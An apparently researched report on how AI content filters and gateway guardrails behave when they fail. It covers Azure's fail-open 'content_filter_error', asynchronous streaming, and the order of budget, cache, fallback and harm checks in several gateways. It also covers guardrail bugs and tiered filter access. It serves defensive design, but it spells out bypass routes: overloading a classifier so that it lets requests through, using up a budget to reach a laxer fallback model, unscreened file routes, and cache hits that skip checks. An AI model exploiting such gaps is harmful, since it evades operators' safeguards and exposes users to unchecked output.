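Many applications have no reason to check for a "content_filter_error". A typical program sends the prompt, displays the text of the response and handles errors. The sample program in a Microsoft guide to handling content filtering in .NET, the company's programming platform, works this way. It catches exceptions, which are errors that interrupt a program, and this is enough to demonstrate a blocked prompt. But a "content_filter_error" doesn't raise an exception, so a developer who built on the sample would print unfiltered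 answers without knowing it.

Developers who do look for the error may check the wrong field, because its documented name has changed. The October 2024 documentation calls the field "content_filter_result", as did Microsoft in November 2025. By April 2026 the documented name was the plural "content_filter_results". A response that a developer posted in January 2025 contained both fields, with the error in the singular one and nothing in the plural one. A program written to the 2026 documentation would have missed that error, so it is safer to check both fields.

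A stricter program would confirm that the filter ran by displaying an answer only if the response contained a verdict for each of the four categories. Microsoft's *Guardrail annotations (classic)* calls these verdicts annotations and explains that customers can enable them even for filters they have set not to block content. This design follows Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults, and it works whatever name Microsoft gives the error field. However, verdicts can be missing even when the filter is working. Microsoft's *Content streaming* lists two causes, annotations that nobody has enabled and an outdated version of the programming interface. In either case the program would refuse every answer, so its developer would notice the problem quickly.

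Apart from the filter, Microsoft monitors the service for content and behaviour that suggest a customer is breaking its terms. This monitoring may catch some of what passes during a filter outage, and Microsoft could then act against an abusive customer, but the user would already have the answer.

### Developers' reports of persistent errors

Developers have reported the error lasting much longer than the brief interruptions the documented rule suggests. In a January 2024 thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT-4 content_filter_error*, one user said that a script that had worked the day before now returned an empty answer with the error attached. Another had seen the same error for four days. The script worked again when its owner switched from GPT-4 to an older model, and a second developer got answers by removing the part of the request that let the model call outside tools. The error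 seems to have been tied to a particular kind of request, so resending the same request would probably not have helped.

These cases do not quite fit the documentation. According to the message, the contents were not filtered, but the script's owner received none, even though the service had counted 1,192 tokens (words or pieces of words) for the answer. The same error code can therefore accompany a missing answer as well as one that arrived unchecked.

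The response posted in January 2025 does show an unchecked answer. In *Azure OpenAI Content Filter Result is always content_filter_error*, henry_coding101 (2025) was working in Cantonese, which is not one of the languages Microsoft names, and had found that the filter did not recognise a local word for wrist-cutting. The developer added the word to a blocklist, a customer's own list of banned terms. The blocklist worked on prompts, but the check on answers failed every time, according to the post's title, and the service delivered the full text with a "finish_reason" of "stop". In the posted example, the classifiers had rated the prompt safe in all four categories, so only the check on the answer had failed.

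In that example, the model took the word to mean clapping, so its answer was wrong but harmless. But the developer had added the blocklist because the standard filter missed a term for self-harm, and the list had no effect on what the model wrote. The replies suggested checking the configuration, shortening the input, retrying and contacting Microsoft's support. Nobody identified the cause, and one reader complained that a language model had written the replies.

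A few forum posts cannot establish how common the error is, but they do show how people discover it. The developers in 2024 noticed because their answers were empty, and henry_coding101 noticed while testing whether a banned word would get through. As Saltzer and Schroeder would have predicted, nobody reported noticing the error from an ordinary answer that arrived unfiltered.

### What an outage costs under each choice

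Suppose a service handles 10 million requests a day, the filter fails to run on 0.1% of them, and 1% of all requests are harmful. The filter then misses 10,000 requests a day, of which 100 are harmful. If the service fails open, it sends those 100 to the model unfiltered. If it fails closed, it blocks them but also refuses 9,900 legitimate requests.

The better choice depends on how bad each mistake is. Let *D* be the average damage from one harmful request that reaches the model, *R* the damage from refusing one legitimate request, and *p* the harmful share of the unchecked requests. Failing open does less damage when *pD* is smaller than (1 − *p*)*R*, or equivalently when *D*/*R* is smaller than (1 − *p*)/*p*. If 1% of the unchecked requests are harmful, failing closed is worthwhile only if one harmful request does more damage than 99 wrongful refusals. The model's own training also lowers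 *D*. If the model itself refuses nine in ten harmful requests, only ten of the 100 get a harmful answer.

By this calculation, the outage may look unimportant. Suppose the filter catches 95% of harmful requests when it works. Over a normal day, it receives 99,900 harmful requests and misses 4,995. Another 100 arrive while it is down. It would have missed five of those anyway, so the outage adds 95, or about 2%, to the number that get through. An operator with a fixed budget might reasonably spend it on a better classifier before trying to reduce downtime.

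This argument assumes that failures are spread evenly, but real outages come in stretches. If failures were random, a single retry would nearly solve the problem, because only ten of the 10,000 requests would fail a second time. But one-thousandth of a year is almost nine hours, and a filter that failed for that long without a break would let through about 3.65 million requests in a row, 36,500 of them harmful. The yearly total would be the same, but users would have hours to discover that the usual refusals had stopped and to tell others. Retries wouldn't help, and they would add load to a filter that was already failing.

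If all customers are equally busy, an average failure rate of 0.1% could also mean that the filter never works on the answers sent to one customer in a thousand, which is roughly the situation henry_coding101 described.

Heavy use is a likely cause of failure because a classifier has limited capacity. For Amazon's Bedrock, a competitor to Azure OpenAI, AWS's *Quotas* lists a limit of 1,500 calls a minute to one standalone harm check for each account and region, and warns that the service may reject a sudden burst of calls even below that limit. An application that made 3,000 calls in a minute would get no verdict for at least half of them, and its developer would have to decide what happens to those requests. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails now supports cross-region inference* (2025) announced an option to spread the checks across data centres in several regions during peak demand.

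An attacker could try to cause the overload by flooding the service with long requests and sending harmful ones among them. This would take little skill, although the forum posts describe faults rather than attacks. Suppose an attack raised the harmful share of the 10,000 unchecked requests from 1% to 20%. Failing open would then send 2,000 harmful requests to the model, failing closed would refuse 8,000 legitimate ones, and the threshold for *D*/*R* would fall from 99 to 4. A policy chosen for accidental outages may therefore be wrong for deliberate ones.

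Failing open makes sense where interruptions are disruptive and users have little opportunity to do harm. A company that uses a model to summarise its own meetings, for staff who have logged in by name, loses more from a morning without summaries than from a few unchecked ones. A public service for children should fail closed, and so should an anonymous image generator, since the Grok affair showed how quickly people exploit one with weak checks. A bare error message may itself harm a suicidal user, so a service that people turn to in distress should send a fixed reply with a crisis number, which needs neither the model nor the filter.

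Operators can also choose an intermediate response, such as holding the answer until a second classifier has checked it. The second classifier should run independently of the first. Azure's filter runs on Azure AI Content Safety, so an application that uses the standalone version of that service as a backup may lose both at once.

The one advantage of Microsoft's design over a filter that fails closed is that customers can choose whether to use an unchecked answer. They can discard an answer that arrives with an error attached, whereas they couldn't recover one that Microsoft withheld. But developers who never read about the error receive unchecked answers by default. MuleSoft's gateway, which can send requests to Amazon's harm check, instead refuses a request by default when that check fails.

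### Text that arrives before the verdict

A service can discard an unchecked answer only if the user has not yet seen it. Most chatbots stream their answers, displaying the text as the model writes it, so checking the text before displaying it adds a delay. In Azure's default mode, the service buffers part of the answer, runs the filter on it, and releases it if it passes. The text appears in chunks, with a short wait before each, but the filter has checked all of it.

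With the alternative, the asynchronous filter, the service sends each token immediately. If the classifiers find a violation, the service stops the stream and sends a warning. Microsoft guarantees the warning within about 1,000 characters of the offending text, or roughly 170 English words, which is enough for a short set of instructions or a complete threatening message.

The harm from the delay depends on who or what receives the text. If the model writes 400 characters a second, the warning comes two and a half seconds late. A person who reads four words a second will have read about ten words by then, so if the application removes the passage at once, as Microsoft recommends, most of it will go unread. Removal doesn't help if a program has already stored the passage or carried out a command in it, and it helps little if a user is recording the screen.

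Two sample streams in Microsoft's documentation show how an application could easily mishandle the late verdicts. In one, a user asks for the lyrics of "Hey Jude". The service starts to send them, then reports that a 991-character stretch is safe in all four harm categories. In its next message, the service reports protected material in the same stretch and ends the answer. A program that treated the first verdict as final would have approved the text. In the other sample, the user asks what colour is. After the model finishes, the service sends a "finish_reason" of "stop" before it sends the last set of verdicts, so a program that stopped reading the stream at "stop" would miss them.

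Microsoft has nevertheless made this mode easier to get. In October 2024 it was a preview feature, open only to customers Microsoft had approved to modify their filters. By April 2026 it was generally available to all customers, although whoever switches it on still needs permission within their organisation to edit the filter's settings. Microsoft suggests the asynchronous filter for internal development tools and creative writing assistants, and the default mode for customer-facing chatbots in regulated industries.

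Developers may also switch to the asynchronous filter because responses stream slowly. *Azure OpenAI Slow to Stream*, a help page for the popular programming toolkit AI SDK, addresses complaints that Azure's answers arrive slowly and in big chunks. One fix it passes on from users is to change the streaming mode to the asynchronous filter. The chunks appear when the filter checks text before it is sent, so a developer who follows this advice to make a product feel faster also delays its harm check. The checks and their thresholds stay the same.

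Under its Customer Copyright Commitment, Microsoft offers to defend customers against certain copyright claims over what the models produce. The commitment may not cover text that the asynchronous filter flags only after the service has sent it.

Bedrock offers nearly the same choice. In its default synchronous mode, the service holds back one or more chunks until its guardrails have scanned them. In asynchronous mode, it sends chunks immediately and scans them in the background. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* warns that the user may see inappropriate content until the scan finishes, after which the guardrails block the remaining chunks.

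| | Azure OpenAI | Amazon Bedrock |
|---|---|---|
| Default mode | Checks buffered text, then releases it | Checks buffered text, then releases it |
| Asynchronous mode | Sends text at once and stops the stream after a violation | Sends text at once and blocks later chunks after a violation |
| Stated limit on the delay | About 1,000 characters | None |
| What the customer gives up | Possibly copyright protection for text flagged late | Masking of sensitive information |
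| Where the customer sets the mode | In the filter configuration for a deployment | In the individual request |

Masking is unavailable in the faster mode because it replaces personal data, such as a phone number, with a placeholder, and the service can't replace a number that the user has already received. A Bedrock customer who relies on guardrails to keep personal data out of answers therefore has to use the slower mode.

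The last row of the table may matter more in practice. On Azure, someone with permission to edit filters changes the mode for a whole deployment (one installed copy of a model with its settings). On Bedrock, a programmer changes it by adding one parameter to the code that sends the request, so two features of the same product can use the same guardrail with different timing. A reviewer who checks only the guardrail's configuration would not see the difference.

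### Who pays for a blocked request

Microsoft charges for evaluating a prompt even if Azure's filter blocks it. If the filter blocks the answer instead, Microsoft charges for the prompt and for everything the model generated before the block. The rule is the same in both streaming modes.

The metering step, which counts what each customer owes, therefore can't be limited to requests that pass the harm check. The exact order can't be inferred from the bill, because a service could run the filter first and then record the charge for a blocked prompt.

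In the October 2024 version of the rule, directly after explaining the charge for a blocked prompt, Microsoft wrote that customers would pay for both prompt and completion tokens because of the filter's "asynchronous nature". This may mean that the model could begin to write before the filter had finished checking the prompt. For a blocked prompt, the April 2026 version mentions only the evaluation of the prompt, so Microsoft has either changed the charge or described it more precisely.

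AWS bills blocked requests differently. If a guardrail blocks a prompt, AWS charges for the guardrail's evaluation but not for the model. If it blocks an answer, the customer pays for the evaluations of both the prompt and the answer, and for the model's work. AWS also prices each type of guardrail policy separately and charges only for the ones a customer has configured, so customers can see what each harm check costs and save money by using fewer of them.

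Under both rules, the application's owner pays something for other people's abuse. Someone who sends thousands of forbidden prompts to a chatbot runs up its owner's bill even if the filter blocks every one. The owner therefore has a financial reason to identify and ban such users, or to screen prompts before they reach the cloud service. The owner also has a reason to put a login or a quota ahead of the harm check, an order that produces commercial replies to harmful requests.

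The two failed responses on the forums also include token counts, 1,192 for the empty answer of January 2024 and 138 for the unfiltered answer of January 2025. It is unknown whether Microsoft billed for them. Counting tokens takes far less computation than classifying them, so it is unsurprising that counting continued when a fault stopped the filter. An operator who watched only usage and spending would have seen two normal requests.

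## Gateways and agent toolkits: how developers set the order

Microsoft decides where Azure's content filter runs. When a company puts a gateway in front of Azure, the gateway adds its own budgets, cache and guardrails, and often a second provider to use when Azure is down. Some gateway makers fix the order of these steps, while others let the company's developers rearrange them.

### Budget limits and harm checks

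AISIX, a gateway made by API7, runs its harm check before its budget check. According to API7's *Traffic Controls*, the gateway identifies the caller, finds the requested model, runs the input guardrails, checks the budget, applies rate limits and finally looks for a cached answer. A harmful request from an account that has spent its budget gets HTTP status 422 and a content-filter error, according to API7's *Guardrail Behavior*. A harmless request from the same account gets status 429 and a billing error. In API7's example, the billing error includes the budget, the amount spent and the seconds until the budget resets.

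Prism, a gateway from Future AGI, uses the opposite order. Its *How it works* page lists a priority number for each step, and lower numbers run first. Login is 20, the cache 35, the budget check 40, the harm check 50 and the rate limit 80. A harmful request from an over-budget account therefore gets only the budget rejection.

Other gateways document less of their order. LiteLLM checks keys and budgets first, so an over-budget request probably never reaches a guardrail. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, introduced dollar budgets for its AI Gateway in June (*Control AI costs with spend limits*, 2026). Its *Spend limits* page places the budget check before the call to the provider. The prompt guardrails also run before that call, but neither this page nor *Usage considerations* says which runs first. LangWatch's *Guardrails* doesn't place its checks relative to budgets either.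 TrueFoundry's *AI Gateway Guardrails Overview* numbers the steps from the first guardrail to the final answer but leaves out keys, budgets and caching.

| Gateway | Documented order before the model runs | Reply to a harmful request from an over-budget account |
|---|---|---|
| AISIX | Key, model, harm check, budget, rate limit, cache | Content-filter error (422) |
| Prism | Key, cache, budget, harm check, rate limit | Budget rejection |
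| LiteLLM | Key and budget, rate limits, router; harm check not placed | Probably a budget rejection |
| Cloudflare | Budget and harm check, in an unstated order | Budget error (429) or "prompt blocked" message |
| LangWatch | Budget and harm check, in an unstated order | Budget error (402) or guardrail error (403) |
| TrueFoundry | Harm checks only | Not documented |

The status code matters because a program usually receives it before any person does. Status 429 means "too many requests", and many programs respond by waiting and trying again. A program that gets a 429 for a harmful request may therefore resend it when the budget resets. A 403 or 422 more often prompts a developer to check the request itself.

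Because AISIX applies the budget and the rate limit after the harm check, neither limits how often the classifier runs. If a faulty program exhausted its budget and then retried once a second for a day, it could cause 86,400 classifier runs without any model calls. Those runs may cost money. LangWatch meters every guardrail call, and Cloudflare charges for the model behind its guardrails.

Zuplo, another gateway maker, lets an application's owner reorder or disable the steps in its chain. Zuplo's *Budgets and Costs* tells developers to put the budget step after the one that names a fallback model, so that a request over budget can switch to that model. Team-wide and gateway-wide spending limits run outside the application's chain, so according to Zuplo (2026) they still apply whatever the owner changes. This resembles MITRE's advice to force every path through a single check, although the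 check here is on spending. The owner could still reorder or disable a harm check inside the application's chain.

### Cached answers returned before a harm check

Prism looks in its cache before it runs a harm check. If it finds an identical earlier request, it returns the stored answer and skips the budget, guardrail and rate-limit checks. Logging still runs, so the operator has a record of the request but no harm-check result. API7 Gateway also checks its cache before moderation, while API7's other product, AISIX, runs moderation first. API7's *Why Semantic AI Caching Needs Policy Boundaries* (2026) explains that on a cache hit, neither the request nor the answer gets a new check.

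This order is recent for one of API7 Gateway's moderation steps, which uses an Amazon service. In version 3.10.2, the step ran before the cache lookup, so it checked every request, but it examined the raw request, including the formatting around the prompt. In version 3.10.3, released on 14 July 2026, API7 moved the step later so that it would examine the decoded prompt, as the model receives it. This agrees with the lesson of CWE-696 that a check should wait for a request's final form. The move made the check more accurate, but the step now runs after the cache lookup, so it no longer checks requests that hit the cache.

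A stored answer has usually passed the operator's checks once, when the model first wrote it. If the operator later tightens the harm rules, old answers stay available until they expire. In API7 Gateway, answers to identical requests last an hour by default and answers to similar ones last a day, while Cloudflare's *Caching* allows up to a month. Caching can also prolong the effect of an outage. If a harm check fails open for one minute, the gateway could store an unchecked answer for a day. For a question that users ask 200 times an hour, it could then send that answer about 4,800 times after the check has recovered.

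A cached answer may also be wrong for a different caller, for example when an answer that suits an adult reaches a child using another application. API7 Gateway keeps each route's cached answers separate by default but lets different callers on the same route share them. AISIX keeps each caller's answers private unless the operator chooses to share them, according to API7's *Response Caching*.

Semantic caching can also return the wrong answer, because it reuses a stored answer when a new prompt is close enough in meaning to an old one. API7 Gateway's default threshold is a similarity of 0.95. A question about which cleaning products are safe to mix differs by only two letters from one about which are unsafe. API7 recommends testing such pairs, including prompts that differ by a negation, a name or a date, before relying on the threshold.

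The argument for putting the cache before the safety check is that it saves time and money. A cached answer can arrive almost at once, while Cloudflare's guardrails typically add about 500 milliseconds. If 30% of a million daily requests hit the cache, running the safety check before the cache takes 300,000 more classifier runs a day, mostly on requests whose answers have already passed.

An operator could keep most of this saving by including the version of the harm rules in the cache key, so that any change to the rules would make the old answers unreachable. API7 Gateway lets operators add custom variables to the key, and AISIX lets them purge stored answers without turning the cache off. Neither method would record a harmful request that hits the cache first. API7 advises bypassing the cache for traffic that needs a fresh decision each time.

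Cloudflare's description of cache hits doesn't mention guardrails. On a cache hit, a system that Intel built on LiteLLM returns the stored answer after checking the key, spending and rate limit, and Intel's list of steps includes no harm check. In both cases, a developer would have to test a cached request to find out whether a guardrail runs.

### Fallback to a model without the same filter

When a provider fails, a gateway can send the request to another one. Azure's filter is part of Azure's service, so it doesn't check requests sent elsewhere. The new provider may have its own filter, but Liao notes in *Keep AI interactions secure and risk-free with Guardrails in AI Gateway* that built-in safety features vary with each company's policies, legal obligations and tolerance for risk. Liao's post announced Cloudflare's guardrails and presented them as the solution, because a check in the gateway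 applies whichever provider answers.

A gateway can also skip one of its own checks during a fallback if the operator attached that check to a single model. In AISIX, an operator can put several models in a group, and the gateway chooses among them, for instance when one fails. AISIX selects model filters by the model or group name the caller used. If an operator attaches a keyword filter to model *m* and later adds *m* to group *g*, the filter runs on requests addressed to *m* but not on requests addressed to *g*, even when AISIX sends them to *m*. Filters attached to the caller, the team or the whole environment still run.

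Developers can make a similar mistake without using a group. A filter attached to "openai/\*" covers every OpenAI model that callers reach through that entry. If a developer later adds a separate entry for one of those models, requests for it no longer match the general entry, so the filter stops applying to them.

A gateway that treated Azure's 400 error for a blocked prompt as an outage would fall back to another provider, which might answer the prompt. Operators should therefore find out which errors trigger a fallback before adding one.

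Budgets can also trigger a fallback. Cloudflare and Zuplo both let operators switch to a cheaper model when the budget runs out. A user who learned that the cheaper model refused less could reach it on purpose by using up an allowance, which is easier than causing an outage at a large provider.

### Routes that no harm check covers

AISIX has five routes for uploading, listing, looking up, downloading and deleting files stored with a model provider. According to API7, no guardrail runs on any of them, whatever the operator has configured. Suppose a company has banned the name of a secret project. AISIX returns a 422 error if an employee pastes a document containing the name into a chat, but sends the same document to the provider unchanged if the employee uploads it as a file.

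The gap doesn't show up in AISIX's telemetry, the data the gateway records about its own operation. When a guardrail fails open, AISIX writes the reason in the request's usage record, and the operator can set an alert for it. On a Files request, no guardrail is due to run, so there is no failure to record. The reason field stays empty, as it does when every check succeeds. The fields for guardrail evidence are empty too. Setting every guardrail to fail closed doesn't help, because that setting applies only to checks the gateway tries to run.

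Batch jobs, in which a customer submits many prompts at once for later processing, may make this gap much larger. AISIX scans the request that starts a batch job, but in OpenAI's batch format this request only identifies an uploaded file that contains the prompts. That file and the file of answers the customer later downloads both pass through the unscreened routes. AISIX creates billing records for the work done inside a batch, but API7 explains that no guardrails ever applied to that work, so a company could be billed for thousands of prompts that no harm check had examined.

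API7 advises customers to screen files before they reach the gateway, and its documentation openly describes the gap that makes this necessary. Other gateways also have gaps. TrueFoundry applies no output guardrails to streamed answers and no guardrails to speech or realtime requests. A parameter in the request therefore determines whether TrueFoundry's output check runs, regardless of the guardrail settings, just as a request parameter determines when Bedrock's checks run.

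Cloudflare's gateway handles streamed answers differently depending on which web address the application calls. At one address, it checks the answer and logs the verdict, but the user gets the whole answer regardless. At the other, it holds the answer until it has checked it, then sends it in one piece. The guardrails also check the web address of a generated image but not the image itself, so a sexualised picture like those in the Grok affair would pass if its address looked harmless.

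An operator can also leave a guardrail unattached by accident. In AISIX, a guardrail applies only where someone has attached it. One created through the API stays unattached until the developer makes a second call to attach it, and deleting a model also deletes that model's guardrail attachments. An unattached guardrail still appears in the dashboard, marked "Not attached", and the gateway logs a single warning.

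### Checks that run alongside the model

A blocking check on a prompt finishes before the model starts. A parallel check starts at the same time as the model, and the gateway cancels the model's work if the prompt fails the check. *Guardrails*, the documentation for another gateway, Hadrian, describes both modes, with blocking as the default. If the model finishes first in parallel mode, Hadrian holds the answer until the check finishes.

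TrueFoundry holds the model request only for checks that rewrite the prompt, for instance to remove a social security number, because the model needs the rewritten version. Checks that only pass or reject a prompt run in parallel with the request. The numbered steps in TrueFoundry's overview describe this order, but they are contradicted by a later warning that input guardrails always run before the gateway sends the request to the model. The order matters for confidential data because a parallel check may reject a prompt after the provider has received it, and cancelling the request doesn't retrieve the text.

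A parallel check saves time. Arora (2025), in *An Introduction to Real-Time Guardrails using Qwen3Guard*, measured a delay of 1 to 1.5 seconds from one openly available safety classifier, two or three times Cloudflare's figure. If a check takes one second and the model takes three, a user waits four seconds with a blocking check and three with a parallel one. The extra model cost is small because the gateway wastes model calls only on prompts that the check rejects. If it rejects 1% of prompts of average length, the waste is at most about 1% of spending on the model. A check on the complete answer still adds a delay because it can't start until the model finishes.

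Arora also questions whether guardrails are necessary when current models have strong safety training. That argument is stronger for an application that uses one well-trained model than for a gateway that may fall back to a different one.

When a chatbot's gateway holds the answer until the checks finish, parallel and blocking checks give the user the same result. An agent is different because it can act through tools, such as an email account or a database. OpenAI's Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents, offers both parallel and blocking guardrails. The parallel ones run while the agent works, including while it uses tools.

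A safety check that runs in parallel with an agent can finish too late to prevent harm. For example, someone might trick an agent into emailing customer records to a stranger. If the agent and the check start together, the model might call the email tool at 0.6 seconds, and the tool might have sent the message by 0.8 seconds. At one second, the check detects the trick and the toolkit stops the agent, but the email has already gone out. A blocking check would have stopped the agent before its first step, but it would also have added a second to every harmless request.

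TrueFoundry handles tools more strictly than prompts. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol, or MCP, a common standard for connecting models to other software. For MCP calls, TrueFoundry starts the tool only after all its checks pass. Each call gets its own checks, so a half-second check on each of five consecutive calls adds 2.5 seconds.

These checks examine only the tool's arguments, not the whole conversation. They can catch a command to delete a database, but they may miss a harmful instruction to email a file, because the arguments don't show what led the agent to send it. An agent that can make payments, publish or delete therefore also needs a blocking check on the original request. A parallel check is easier to justify for an agent that only searches public documents.

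Other gateways can miss tool calls. LangWatch's check on completed answers skips any response that contains a tool call, because there is no ordinary text to evaluate. In AISIX, a guardrail attached to a model never examines MCP calls, so the operator must also attach it to the tool server or the whole environment.

### Failure settings compared

Azure's filter lets requests through when it can't run. Most of these gateways refuse by default and offer failing open as an option.

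| Gateway | Setting | If the check finds harm | If the check cannot run |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrueFoundry | "Enforce" | Blocks | Blocks |
| TrueFoundry | "Enforce But Ignore On Error" | Blocks | Lets through |
| TrueFoundry | "Audit" | Logs and lets through | Lets through |
| LangWatch | Default, for prompts and complete answers | Blocks | Refuses |
| LangWatch | Fail-open option | Blocks | Lets through and logs a warning |
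| LangWatch | Check on each piece of a streamed answer | Stops the stream | Lets through after 50 milliseconds |
| Cloudflare | Category set to "block" | Blocks | Blocks |
| Cloudflare | Category set to "flag" | Flags and lets through | Lets through |
| AISIX | Default since version 0.11.0 | Blocks | Blocks |
| AISIX | "fail_open" | Blocks | Lets through and records the reason |
| Hadrian | Default | Blocks | Blocks |
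| Hadrian | "allow" or "log_and_allow" | Blocks | Lets through |

LiteLLM has no row in the table because its behaviour depends on which outside guardrail the operator connects. It lists dozens of these guardrails and describes several as having a fail-open mode.

TrueFoundry argues for failing open. It suggests starting a new guardrail in "Audit" to see what it would catch, then moving to "Enforce But Ignore On Error", and using "Enforce" where compliance must be strict. It calls the middle setting "the safest default" because an outage at a guardrail provider won't stop the application. Gateways face this risk because many guardrails run on other companies' computers, any of which can fail. But "safest" here refers mainly to uptime. As with Azure's filter, someone could deliberately overload the guardrail so that requests pass unchecked.

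LangWatch gives a similar reason for its 50-millisecond limit, which no setting can change. A slow check on each piece would make the text stutter, which LangWatch considers worse than occasionally letting something through. But a slow classifier may exceed the limit on every piece. Cloudflare's checks typically take 500 milliseconds, ten times as long as LangWatch allows.

LangWatch's documentation also contradicts itself about how an operator would notice that streamed pieces had gone through unchecked. One passage says that the counter of fail-open events leaves out streamed pieces and that operators should look for a warning in the log. Another recommends the same counter as the only signal. An operator who trusted the second passage might see a count of zero and conclude that every piece had passed a check.

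Misleading labels and examples can undermine a strict default. LangWatch's "Default-block on evaluator failure" switch is off by default, so the gateway fails closed. According to the documentation, turning the switch on makes the gateway fail open, the opposite of what its name suggests. Hadrian blocks requests by default when an input check returns an error, but its complete sample configuration sets "log_and_allow", so a developer who copied the sample would unintentionally get the weaker setting.

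Nor are commercial checks always the stricter ones. Zuplo's budgets fail open by default, so a fault in the metering lets customers keep spending.

### Guardrails that silently did not run

Even a correct setting has no effect if a fault in the gateway prevents the check from running. LiteLLM had such a fault. An operator can attach a guardrail to one model, and LiteLLM then has to copy the guardrail's name into the data for each request. It did this for streamed answers but not for complete ones, so the step that runs after the model found no name for complete answers and skipped the guardrail without an error. *fix(proxy): model-level guardrails not executing for non-streaming post_call* (michelligabriele, 2026) added the missing step with about five lines of code and ten tests, and LiteLLM merged it on 18 March. An earlier repair of the same problem had covered only checks that run before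 the model.

Security databases recorded a broader failure in June. VulDB's *litellm <= 1.82.5 Incorrect Authorization (CWE-863)* reports that LiteLLM's banned-keyword list and its Azure content-safety check skipped ordinary chat requests. Both checks looked for a different internal label from the one LiteLLM gave those requests. OSV's *CVE-2026-12797* (2026) lists versions up to 1.82.5 as affected, and Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-51211* (2026) advises updating to 1.82.6 or later.

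According to Red Hat's *CVE-2026-12797*, administrators believe that their content checks are active, "but no input validation actually runs". Red Hat still gives the flaw a preliminary score of only 4.3 out of 10, and OSV lists it as low severity. Both ratings measure damage to a system's confidentiality, integrity and availability, but not the harmful text a model might write without the filter. A company that fixes its most severe flaws first would therefore fix this one late.

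In another LiteLLM fault, the check ran but applied the wrong rules. Amazon's guardrails can have different rules for prompts and answers, for example to remove people's names only from answers. shivamrawat1, who proposed a fix, found that LiteLLM labelled complete answers as prompts when it sent them to Amazon, although it labelled streamed answers correctly. Amazon's service therefore applied the prompt rules to the complete answers, found nothing to block and returned a normal verdict. Monitoring that only checked whether the guardrail had responded would have missed the fault.

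## Filters whose strictness depends on the customer

Some providers deliberately apply different rules to different customers. Their pipelines look up the customer's account first, then use its status to set how strict the harm check is.

A provider can give a customer a looser filter on the basis of verified purpose, meaning evidence that the customer's work, such as treating patients or testing a bank's security, needs otherwise forbidden answers. Providers can also consider commercial standing, meaning how much the customer spends, which contract it has signed, and whether it has an assigned account manager, and they often mix the two criteria.

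### Azure's approval for modified filters

Any Azure customer can loosen the filter until it blocks only high-severity content. Microsoft reserves two more settings for approved customers. "No filters" blocks nothing. "Annotate only" also blocks nothing, but the classifiers still run and the service returns their results with the answer.

In 2023, customers could apply through a form to opt out of Azure OpenAI's content filtering. 9 Spl (2023), in *Regarding opting out of Azure OpenAI content filtering*, wanted to analyse survey responses and asked to opt out because the company's own staff wrote the prompts. A Microsoft employee replied with a link to the form. By September 2024, only "managed" customers could apply, and according to Microsoft's documentation, nobody could become one at the time. Garcia Munoz (2024), in *Configuring content filters with Azure OpenAI Service*, ran into this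 rule while helping a non-profit build chatbots about sexual and reproductive health. Microsoft still had this rule in December 2025. By June 2026, Microsoft accepted applications from customers with a Microsoft account team and from those in an "eligible program", subject to additional requirements.

Bell (2026) reports in *Azure OpenAI API* that a start-up that handles sensitive data applied in spring 2026. The company had already set the filter to block only high-severity content, but the filter still blocked a prompt in which the team could find nothing high-risk, even after they removed every passage that anyone might misread. Microsoft rejected the application as "Unmanaged" and said it was not accepting applications for managed status. The approval process therefore seems to have applied a commercial check first, which ended the application before anyone considered what the company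 does.

In Microsoft 365 Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant for office work, an employer's administrator can give selected staff a switch that turns off "harmful content protection" in chat. Microsoft advises limiting this to people who need it, such as investigators in law enforcement, legal or social work, and kurtsh (2026), in *INFO*, adds medical staff. The switch affects only text answers. Protections against prompt injection (hidden instructions that hijack the model), copyright violations and biological threats stay on for everyone. An employer knows its staff's jobs far better than Microsoft does, but nobody outside the employer checks the administrator's choices.

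### Google's billing condition and what replaced it

Google once tied its filter settings partly to billing. On Vertex AI, its cloud service for businesses, developers who chose BLOCK_NONE, which stops automatic blocking, could receive an error message that listed two ways to get access. They could ask a Google account team to add them to an allowlist, or switch to monthly invoiced billing.

In an undated forum thread, *Trying to understand purpose and safeguards around safety settings*, a game developer looked up the conditions for invoiced billing. The business had to be at least a year old, expect to spend at least $40,000 a year on Google Cloud, and operate in a country where Google offered it. None of these conditions concerned how the customer would use the model. Another participant explained that invoiced billing gives Google a legal entity it can hold responsible. That may help after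 a customer abuses the model, but it doesn't show that the customer needs unfiltered answers.

On 24 September 2024, Google made the condition much less important. Kilpatrick and Basu Mallick (2024), in *Updated production-ready Gemini models, reduced 1.5 Pro pricing, increased rate limits*, announced new default filter settings for two Gemini 1.5 models. The blogger Simon Willison quotes Google as saying it would not apply the filters by default, so that developers could choose their own configuration. In *Has anyone tried Gemini 1.5 pro 002 yet?*, a developer welcomed the change for people who didn't want to "pay thousands in billings" or request exceptions.

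According to Google's *Safety and content filters*, as of July 2026 the configurable filters are off by default for Gemini 2.5 Flash and later models, regardless of the customer's billing type. The filters for child sexual abuse material and sensitive personal information stay on for everyone.

The default setting, OFF, blocks nothing and returns no safety scores. BLOCK_NONE also blocks nothing, but it returns the scores so that developers can apply their own rules. Oddly, developers still need permission to use BLOCK_NONE but not OFF.

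Commercial standing still affects how closely Google watches for abuse. In September 2025, Google exempted customers with invoiced billing from the logging of suspicious prompts. By November 2026, it exempted customers with a Google Cloud Master Agreement, a contract separate from its standard online terms. The new exemption also covers human review of requests to Gemini 4 Argon (Cyber Permissive). Google may log those requests inside the customer's own environment for up to 30 days, but by default its staff review flagged prompts only from customers on the online terms. Google is stricter with the most capable models from other companies, such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos. It logs all prompts to these models and all their responses, and a project can be exempted only with the model maker's approval.

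### Trusted access for security work

OpenAI and Anthropic both run programmes that loosen safeguards for verified security professionals. In April 2026, OpenAI expanded its programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, from a limited group to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams (Tarre, 2026, *OpenAI expands cyber access for verified defenders*). Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes tiers in which more verification unlocks more powerful capabilities. Individuals verify their identity on a website, and companies apply through their OpenAI representative. According to Botcrawl, OpenAI may limit access when it has little visibility into who is making a request or why, for instance when it retains no data or the request comes through another company's platform.

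OpenAI gives the example of a request for code to exploit a known software flaw. The standard version of GPT-5.5 declines and offers defensive help, such as a tool that detects vulnerable versions. For a verified user, the same model builds a vulnerable demonstration server and writes the code to attack it.

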